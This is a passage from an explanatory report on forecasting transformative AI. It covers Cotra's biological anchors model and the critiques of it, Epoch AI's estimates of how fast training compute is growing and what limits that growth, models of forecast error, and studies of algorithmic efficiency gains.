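Almost half of the progress comes from spending, and most of that from the leap to $1 billion by 2025. The combined trends improve the developer's position by about 7.4x a year before 2025 and 2.5x a year afterwards. (The single figure of 3.6x quoted earlier lies between the two.)

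Cotra's full model gives a probability of about 8% that enough compute is affordable by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar. The probability passes 50% in 2052. The gradual levelling-off probably explains much of the gap between 2045 and 2052.

These are probabilities that somebody could afford the training run, and forecasting transformative AI also requires judgement about other factors. Epoch AI reports that Cotra expected the model to overestimate the chances of transformative AI in the near term, because of bottlenecks such as regulation, and to underestimate them later, because researchers would have found other routes by then. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancel out around mid-century and gave 2050 as her median, a round number that would not suggest too much precision. She considered medians from 2040 to 2080 plausible.

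### Which inputs were measured

| Input | Cotra's value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the brain | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Judged: biologists have measured synapses and firing rates, but not FLOP per firing |
| Speed of the model compared with the brain | 10x | Judged |
| Parameters of the large network | 3 × 10¹⁴ | Judged, from measured ratios in much smaller networks |
| Growth of feedback with parameters | power of about 0.8 | Measured on existing models, then extrapolated |
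| Training horizon length | 1 second to 32 years | Judged |
| Lifetime anchor's upward adjustment | about 1,000x | Judged |
| Size of the genome | 750 million bytes | Measured, but its relevance is judged |
| Computation done by evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | Judged, from rough counts of animals |
| Reduced probability of cheap requirements | below 10²⁷ FLOP | Judged, from the absence of transformative models |
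| Weights, including the reserved 10% | 5% to 30% | Judged |
| FLOP per dollar in 2020 | 10¹⁷ | Measured, from chip rental prices and typical use |
| Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | 2.5 years | Judged: an adjustment to measured trends |
| Spending in 2025 and its later growth | $1 billion, doubling every 2.5 years | Judged |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | Judged: an adjustment to a measured 16 months |
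| Ceilings on all three trends | various | Judged |

Only three of the inputs are plainly measured, and two of those are of little use without a judgement about how to apply them. The genome's size is known, but it affects the forecast only if a model can have as few parameters as the genome has bytes. The scaling exponent comes from experiments, but Cotra had to extrapolate it to networks more than a thousand times larger than the largest language model of the time.

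Cotra assumed faster hardware progress than the latest decade of data showed, and slower algorithmic progress than the image study had found. In the straight-line calculation, a hardware doubling time of 3.5 years moves the medium-horizon date from 2045 to 2052. Using the measured 16-month halving time for algorithms has no effect, because the compute requirement reaches its floor before 2045 either way. Without a floor, the date would be 2043 at her rate and 2039 at the measured one. For this anchor, the floor therefore matters more than the rate of algorithmic progress, and no study had measured the floor.

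### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned of catastrophe from AI since the 2000s, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the brain's computation is a fact about one design that evolution happened to find, and that forecasters can't infer from it how much compute the first transformative AI will need, because that AI will use a different and still unknown design. In his view, more estimates of the brain or of evolution therefore don't bring a forecaster any closer to the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* paraphrases him as predicting that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

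Cotra told Filan that forecasts from the 1990s, based on when a computer as powerful as the brain would be cheap, tended to give dates between 2010 and 2030. She thought they had left out the large amount of computation needed to find the brain's program, which her training estimates are meant to cover. Her defenders add that her method would have pointed to around 2050 even if someone had applied it in earlier years, so its date does not keep moving back as critics of the older forecasts would expect. This stability does not show that the date is correct.

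Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the forecast did not make about how developers would build transformative AI and how closely the compute estimates should determine anyone's timelines. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses critics had raised and defended the method as a way to set limits on timelines. In his lay summary, Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he conceded that the number of assumptions made the forecast less reliable, but still found it the most informative one available.

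The anchors can support a claim that transformative AI is likely by some late date, provided that training a very large network by known methods would be enough and that the trends continue. An unknown, more efficient design would only make it arrive sooner. The anchors give much weaker support to a claim that transformative AI won't come early, because such a design could need far less compute than the brain comparison suggests.

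Cotra had some evidence against very low requirements. Her framework predicts that the models of 2020 would be somewhat more capable than bees and well short of mice, which did not look obviously wrong to her. She reasoned that if the requirement were ten orders of magnitude lower, those models should already have rivalled primates or large birds. But comparing a language model with a bee is a matter of judgement, and the check could hardly detect an error of two or three orders of magnitude.

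Yudkowsky's objection therefore weakens the median of 2050 more than it weakens a premise such as Carlsmith's, which requires only that the systems be feasible by 2070. A design that needed unexpectedly little compute would satisfy that premise sooner. Astral Codex Ten judged in 2026 that most of the forecast's disputed assumptions had held up against its critics, but that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seemed plausible.

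### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the biology distracts from the assumption the forecast depends on, that hardware will keep improving for decades. On this view, the model mostly restates that assumption, and a reader who doubts it learns nothing from the anchors.

One way to test this is to assume that hardware progress stops in 2025 and keep the other assumptions unchanged. In the straight-line calculation, the lifetime anchor then becomes affordable around 2030 and the short-horizon anchor around 2045. The medium-horizon model would cost about $75 trillion even after all the algorithmic progress that Cotra allowed, and no developer could afford it this century. The genome, long-horizon and evolution anchors would also remain unaffordable. Anchors with a combined weight of 65% need better hardware to reach their medians before 2100, so the objection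 is right that the forecast depends on hardware progress.

But "mostly" overstates hardware's role in the middle of the forecast. Hardware supplies only three of the 11.5 orders of magnitude that the medium-horizon anchor requires by 2045, while spending supplies more than five. The objection is stronger for later dates. In the straight-line version, spending reaches 1% of the largest economy's output in about 2047 and then grows only 3% a year. Algorithms are at or near their ceilings by then, so hardware provides about nine tenths of the further growth in affordable compute. The rise from 46% in 2050 to 78% in 2100 therefore depends largely on a hardware projection that Cotra considered fairly solid until about 2040 but "substantially more murky" after that.

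### Anchors or growth rates

The same straight-line calculation can show how far the date moves when one part changes.

| Change | Date when compute is affordable |
|---|---|
| Medium-horizon anchor, Cotra's trends | 2045 |
| Lifetime anchor | 2028 |
| Short-horizon anchor | 2036 |
| Genome anchor | 2044 |
| Long-horizon anchor | 2063 |
| Evolution anchor | 2078 |
| Medium-horizon anchor, model ten times smaller | 2038 |
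| Medium-horizon anchor, model ten times larger | 2059 |
| Medium-horizon anchor, all three trends twice as fast after 2025 | 2035 |
| Medium-horizon anchor, all three trends half as fast after 2025 | 2065 |

(A tenfold change in the model's size changes the training compute about a hundredfold, because a larger model also needs more feedback.)

Choosing a different anchor can move the date by up to 50 years. Even the step from short to long horizons, which changes only how soon the learner gets feedback, moves it by 27 years. Doubling or halving the growth rates produces dates that span 30 years. The date depends on both the anchor and the growth rates, and their effects interact. An extra order of magnitude in the compute requirement delays the date by about two and a half years while all the trends continue, but by seven and a half once only hardware is improving quickly.

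In Cotra's output, however, the anchors account for nearly all the uncertainty. She entered each trend as a single path without a range, so the spread from 8% in 2030 to 78% in 2100 reflects her uncertainty about how much compute is enough. Including uncertainty about hardware or spending would have widened the spread further.

Hadshar shows how far the date can move when the requirement stays fixed. Hadshar keeps Cotra's anchors and weights but takes the other inputs from the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. They expected hardware prices to halve every 4.1 years, spending to start from $35 million in 2024 and double every 8.4 years, and algorithms to improve somewhat faster than Cotra assumed. With these inputs, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 falls from 46% to 20%, and the median moves from 2050 to about 2090. The median is about 2065 with their most aggressive inputs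 and beyond 2100 with their most conservative ones.

The comparison is inexact because the tournament's questions differed from Cotra's. The superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, for instance, while she allowed for efficiency gains specific to machine learning. They also did not endorse her model. When asked directly, they gave transformative AI by 2070 a probability of 3.75%, compared with about 35% from the model with their inputs. Adjusting their algorithmic forecast by hand, as Cotra had adjusted hers, made little difference. The largest cause of the 40-year shift was the doubling time for spending, which Cotra had derived from companies' cash reserves and borrowing power.

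## The growth of training compute

A forecast like Cotra's needs a figure for how fast developers' training compute is growing. Most leading developers do not publish the compute behind their models, so Epoch AI estimates it one model at a time. Its database covers more than 3,200 systems, the oldest from 1950.

### Estimating one model's compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, describes two main methods. One counts operations. When a language model processes a token (a word or part of one), it performs about two FLOP per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

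training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens × passes through the data

The first transformer, the 2017 network from which today's language models descend, had 213 million parameters and trained on 7.5 billion tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the estimate of its training compute is 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸.

The other method starts from the hardware:

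training FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips reach in practice, usually 30–50% in large runs because the chips spend time waiting for memory and the network. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on a chip with a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and estimated the total at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

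If neither method is possible, Epoch AI estimates the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Researchers can't use that estimate to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimate already assumes a relationship between them.

Epoch AI gives each compute estimate a 90% confidence interval of a factor of 3, 10 or about 31 in either direction. OpenAI's GPT-4 has the widest interval because its estimate depends on second-hand reports. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI used about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the chips' peak speed, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's figure, but the confidence interval runs from about 6 × 10²³ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

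The trend is more reliable than its individual points because independent errors largely cancel out, but an error shared by all the recent models would still distort it. If Epoch AI underestimated the training compute of today's models threefold compared with those of ten years ago, the true growth rate would be 5.0x a year instead of the measured 4.5x.

### The trend line depends on the models

Epoch AI estimates the growth rate of training compute by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date. It gets the confidence interval by randomly resampling the models many times and refitting the line each time. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán did this for Epoch AI with 333 "notable" models and with several narrower groups. Models counted as notable if they set a benchmark record, had over 1,000 citations, were historically important or attracted many users.

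| Models | Period, up to May 2024 | Yearly growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Ten largest at the time of release | from 2010 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Ten largest, leaving out two versions of AlphaGo | from about 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Ten largest, including them | from about 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
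| Ten largest language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

Sevilla and Roldán recommended 4x to 5x a year as a summary of the growth rate. The intervals cover chance variation within each group, but the choice of group affects the estimate more. At 3.3x a year, training compute takes 5.8 years to grow a thousandfold, and at 9.5x it takes 3.1 years. There is good reason to set aside the 9.5x rate, because language models started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields until about 2020. Leaving out AlphaGo is also reasonable, because most of its compute went into simulating games, but this is still a judgement, and it raises the recent rate from 3.3x to 4.2x.

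The estimated growth rate also depends on the starting year. Growth sped up markedly around 2010, so a line fitted to the whole database would be flatter than one starting in 2010, and someone extrapolating the earlier trend in 2009 would have greatly underestimated later training compute. Sevilla and Roldán could not rule out that growth is still accelerating, but they found that it slowed among the largest models around 2018. Perhaps developers had been using up spare computing capacity until then and afterwards had to build dedicated clusters, but Sevilla and Roldán were not confident in this explanation.

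GPT-4 is one test of the trend. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, growth of 4x to 5x a year predicts between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 falls inside that range, but the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4 and its contemporaries. A forecaster in June 2020 would have found annual growth of 3.2x for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones, which predicts between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That range also contains the GPT-4 estimate, but its upper end is almost nine times its lower end for a forecast less than three years ahead.

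### What developers have disclosed since 2025

Epoch AI's dashboard shows training compute growing 5x a year since 2020, and Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The summary, from 2026, still lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The compute used in the largest known run grew 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If there had been no larger run by July 2026, the rate since GPT-3 would have dropped to 3.3x a year.

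Public data can't show whether the largest training runs paused. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on the training of closed models has been limited since early 2025. From outside, a pause would look much the same as a decision to stop publishing training details.

Growth in training compute did slow somewhat among the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown 56-fold. The largest models, which weren't always the most capable, stayed on the trend for longer. OpenAI had found that extra post-training, the stage after learning from text in which a model is trained in reasoning and other skills, improved results more cheaply than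 a larger initial run. It also wanted to release GPT-5 quickly, so it applied the new methods to a smaller model.

Later models may return to the trend. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that post-training would soon use enough compute to push total training compute up again. Josh You, an analyst there, told the publication Transformer that he did not expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. If total training compute had grown 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached that level by the end of 2025.

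The definition of training compute also leaves out much of the compute that developers use for research and development. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies. Final runs took about 10% at OpenAI in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A developer can therefore greatly increase its R&D compute while the training compute that Epoch AI measures stays flat.

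### Spending, cheaper computation and longer runs

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69x a year, the length of the run 1.53x, and the speed of each chip 1.41x. These multiply to 3.6x a year, somewhat below the 4.2x for total training compute, because the models with missing data differ from one factor to another.

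Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0x to 3.1x. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard shows costs growing faster, at 3.5x a year, and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives compute growth of 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. Spending already includes most of the effect of longer runs, because using the same chips for twice as long costs about twice as much.

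Compute per dollar has a much longer record of growth than spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has grown about 1.5x a year for six decades, through several changes of technology. This makes it a more reliable basis for forecasts than spending, although it too depends on companies continuing to invest in better chips. Spending has grown quickly for about a decade because a small number of companies decided to spend more, and they can decide not to, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

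Sarma and colleagues see some predictive value in those decisions, because they reflect informed bets by people with money at stake. This is a fair reason to trust spending that companies have already committed, but it gives little reason to trust projections for the 2030s. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If costs grew 3.5x a year, a run in 2030 would cost about $260 billion, and if final runs still made up a tenth of research compute, its developer would be spending $2.6 trillion a year on research compute. At the 2.4x annual growth that Cottier and colleagues found, the 2030 run would cost $40 billion.

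### Power, chips, data and capital

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) examined limits from power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (delays in passing information between and within chips). It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, meaning only that a developer could do it if someone paid for it. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach that size in the spring of 2029 if it grew 5x a year, or at the end of 2030 if it grew 3x a year.

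The power supply has so far kept up with the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported in September 2025 that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. Builders can complete a gigawatt site in about two years.

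The largest known data centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 35% utilization, it could perform about 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year since Grok 4, a run on that trend would now need almost exactly that much and would occupy the whole site for more than three months. Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, but a run on the same trend would then need all of it for more than eight months. Developers can shorten these runs by linking several sites or by using less precise numbers, which current chips process faster.

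Developers have limited room to make training runs longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. The longest runs should reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029). Run length has recently grown about 1.4x a year. If it stopped growing and nothing made up for the loss, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

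Chip supply is growing more slowly than the leading developers' use of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. OpenAI's total compute grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025 because the company took a larger share of the world's supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow 4x a year while the total grows 3x. Within five years they would have about 80%, and after that their compute could grow barely faster than chip production. Training also competes for chips with serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens was growing about 10x a year in mid-2026, while the capacity to supply them was growing 3x to 4x.

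It is harder to estimate when a lack of data would limit the growth of compute. In its 2025 article on GPT-5, Epoch AI named shortages of good text and of post-training environments as possible reasons why compute might grow more slowly than expected. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations or in the real world.

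Capital looks like the tightest constraint after about 2027. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of gross world product, and takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Some developers are still expanding quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and had reached nearly $10 billion in a single quarter. But once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, 4x growth would require total investment to more than double every year, even with cheaper chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8% of today's gross world product. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI were already speeding up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise, compute would grow much more slowly, though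 it would still grow because even flat investment adds chips every year.

### What a slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizons. In their model, an AI model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers use for experiments. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of time horizons both by making training runs smaller and by slowing algorithmic progress.

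From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. Combined with the model, this implies a simple proportion:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so a fall from 4x a year to 2x halves the rate. A time horizon that had been doubling every seven months would then double every 14 months. Going from one hour to 160 hours would take eight and a half years instead of a little over four.

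Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at its 2029–2030 rate. In their forecast, AI models reach a time horizon of one month at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the period of slower growth.

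The most important assumption is that compute, not researchers' labour, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve their own software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable. In an appendix they add human labour to the model, and the result stays the same if labour slows down along with compute. If AI systems supplied a large amount of research labour, labour would no longer slow down with compute, and the delay could shrink or disappear.

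The past data can't test this because compute, time horizons and the number of researchers all rose over the same years, so a model based on any one of them would fit. Whitfill and colleagues checked another part of the theory with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used the same methods but different amounts of compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar slope in both families, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within them. The gains levelled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute, which the researchers partly attributed to the larger Llama models having too little data for their size. They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive.

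The simple proportion also holds only if training runs use a constant share of research compute. OpenAI departed from this in 2025, when its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion while GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How error grows with distance

A trend predicts less reliably the further a forecaster extends it, even when there is no known obstacle. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how much less reliably, using cost records for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly picked a past date, fitted a trend to the years just before it, and compared the resulting forecast with what happened.

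They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the shocks stay in the series. A straight-line fit like Epoch AI's treats deviations from the line as temporary, which makes distant forecasts look safer than they are. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, m the number of past yearly changes used and τ the number of years ahead, then:

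mean squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the accumulation of new shocks. The τ²/m comes from estimating the drift from limited data, an error that recurs in every year of the forecast. This term exceeds the first once the forecast covers a longer period than the data. The fraction in front accounts for K also being an estimate.

For transistors, K was 0.24 and the drift was 0.50 a year, meaning that costs fell by about 40% a year. Suppose a forecaster has 16 yearly changes, the number between 2010 and 2026.

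| Forecast for | Years ahead | Typical error in cost | The same error in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4 | 1.8x | 1.2 |
| 2040 | 14 | 3.7x | 2.6 |
| 2070 | 44 | 27x | 6.6 |

(Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts only up to 20 years ahead, so the last row goes beyond their evidence. They also found that one year's shock tends to carry over into the next, which makes the real errors larger.)

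The formula probably applies well to FLOP per dollar, which is the same kind of quantity as the costs in the study, including those of transistors, memory chips and hard drives. Trends broke in some of the 53 records, but the forecasts were still useful on average. A forecaster would gain little from the other common method, which predicts costs from total production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

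Training compute as a whole grows 5x a year, a drift of 1.6. That is almost twice the drift of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's study. Faster technologies in the study also had larger shocks, and extending the fitted relationship to a drift of 1.6 gives a K of about 1.2. The typical error would then be 1.9 years for a forecast four years ahead and 4.3 years for one fourteen years ahead.

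Those figures are probably too small for the 2030s. Farmer and Lafond studied the costs of technologies, which can fall for decades without straining anyone's budget, whereas most of the growth in training compute comes from spending, which can't outgrow the economy for long. They also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because those had not clearly improved. Finally, the formula treats surprises in either direction as equally likely, but limits on capital and chip supply make a shortfall after 2027 more likely than an equally large surprise upwards, unless AI has begun to raise economic growth by then.

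## The growth of algorithmic efficiency

Training compute is one factor in effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency is the other. Researchers usually report efficiency as a halving time, the number of months in which the training compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. If a result takes 10²⁴ FLOP today and the halving time is eight months, it will take 5 × 10²³ FLOP in eight months and about 3.5 × 10²³ in a year. The yearly gain follows from the halving time:

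yearly gain = 2^(12 / halving time in months)

A halving every 16 months is a gain of 1.7x a year, and a halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8x.

Efficiency is harder to measure than compute. Epoch AI can estimate compute one model at a time, but measuring efficiency requires an old model and a new one that perform equally well. Such pairs are rare because old benchmarks become too easy for new models, and old models score near zero on new benchmarks. A new model also usually differs from an old one in its algorithms, data and compute at once. Forecasters would like to know what an old method could achieve with today's compute, but almost nobody uses that much compute on an old method.

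### Matching AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute newer networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the boom in neural networks. They trained each network on the same dataset, ImageNet, and counted the FLOP it used before its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of images, as AlexNet's did. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as many operations per pass. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Cotra adjusted this figure for her forecast.

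Hernandez and Brown's estimate is more direct than most later ones because they kept the dataset and the target score fixed and changed only the method. Even so, small choices affected the result. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. Smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by 2x to 4x without meaningfully changing their final accuracy. Efficiency also grew faster in Go, the video game Dota and machine translation than in image classification.

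Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* fitted a statistical model to about a hundred ImageNet classifiers and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which pools several efficiency estimates, gives a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months for this result. That interval includes the earlier ImageNet study's estimate, so the two studies are compatible, although the earlier study's central estimate is 1.7x a year and Epoch's is 2.5x.

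### Language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on the same collections of text. The measure of performance was loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Retraining so many models was impractical, so they fitted an equation:

loss = A / (N^α × e^(at)) + B / (D^β × e^(bt))

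N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. The exponential terms make each parameter and token count for more every year. In the preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, and the interval matches the range of 2x to 6x a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

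The equation assumes that progress is exponential in time, so fitting it estimates the rate of progress but doesn't test whether that rate was steady. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation, including some that allowed the exponents α and β to differ or to change over time, so that better methods could help large models more than small ones. These versions predicted held-out data almost as well as the preferred one, so the data provide little evidence about whether better methods helped large models more.

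The equation also treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach a given capability, while progress shared by all of them had raised efficiency by only 7.5x. Parker Whitfill, lead author of the forecast about compute slowdowns, has argued that ignoring such differences could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction. Anson Ho, the 2024 estimate's first author, discusses this criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Using updated data, he gives a wider interval of 1.5x to 64x a year.

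A lower loss does not necessarily make a model more useful, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned to benchmark scores. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability and difficulty, then related capability to compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four members that shared a training recipe, which isolates k from b. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency was e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6x.

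The estimate depends heavily on those 12 Llama models. The gain is 4x a year with the k from Llama 2 and 20x with that from Llama 3.1. Together, the confidence intervals for the three families run from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate is higher than the 2024 one, probably in part because benchmark scores include some of the gains from post-training, which the earlier study left out.

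### Prices and catching up

*Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given benchmark score. It looked at open models separately to limit the effect of competition on prices, then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cautions that this estimate rests on two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

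The figure is close to the 2.7x from the 2024 study, but it concerns the cost of running models, not of training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) attributes the fall in running costs mainly to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. If this is right, the agreement between the two rates is a coincidence and gives little extra support to either.

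The highest estimates measure how fast developers catch up with an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. This minimum fell by 57x a year on a weighted average and by 16x at the median. The rate for individual scores ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, often because one or two models determined the slope. Scher's overall estimate for catching up was 20x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

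Matching an existing model through distillation takes less compute than reaching the same capabilities first. In an early example cited by Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Many recent models also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores but uses compute that isn't counted in the training total.

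The catch-up rate helps predict how soon other developers will be able to copy a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year when it considers how long governments could control AI by limiting training compute. The rate is less useful for the timelines premise, which concerns when AI of a given capability first exists, because the first developer to reach that capability can't distil it from an existing model.

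### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the innovations behind the 2024 estimate, which implied a total gain of about 22,000x between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Together, the changes made the modern Transformer 7.9x more efficient than an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7x. Even after adding estimates from other research for better data and other changes they had not tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100x.

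They then trained each type of network at many sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9x at one level of loss to 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023, they estimated that replacing LSTMs with early Transformers increased efficiency 352x.

The other innovation whose benefit grows with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. OpenAI's 2020 "Kaplan" rule had favoured large models trained on too little data, and DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" rule corrected this. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the change gave a 3.7x gain, assuming developers had followed each rule in turn. All the other innovations together contributed 2.6x.

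The three factors multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

The straight lines fit the data very closely within the range of the experiments, but that range ends about five orders of magnitude below the compute of 2023, so small errors in slope can greatly change the total gain. Making the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes 25% smaller or larger changes the total to 485x or 35,860x, even when the curves still agree with the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two innovations account for most of the gain in each case. Researchers have spent far longer tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

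### Why these gains cannot be projected separately

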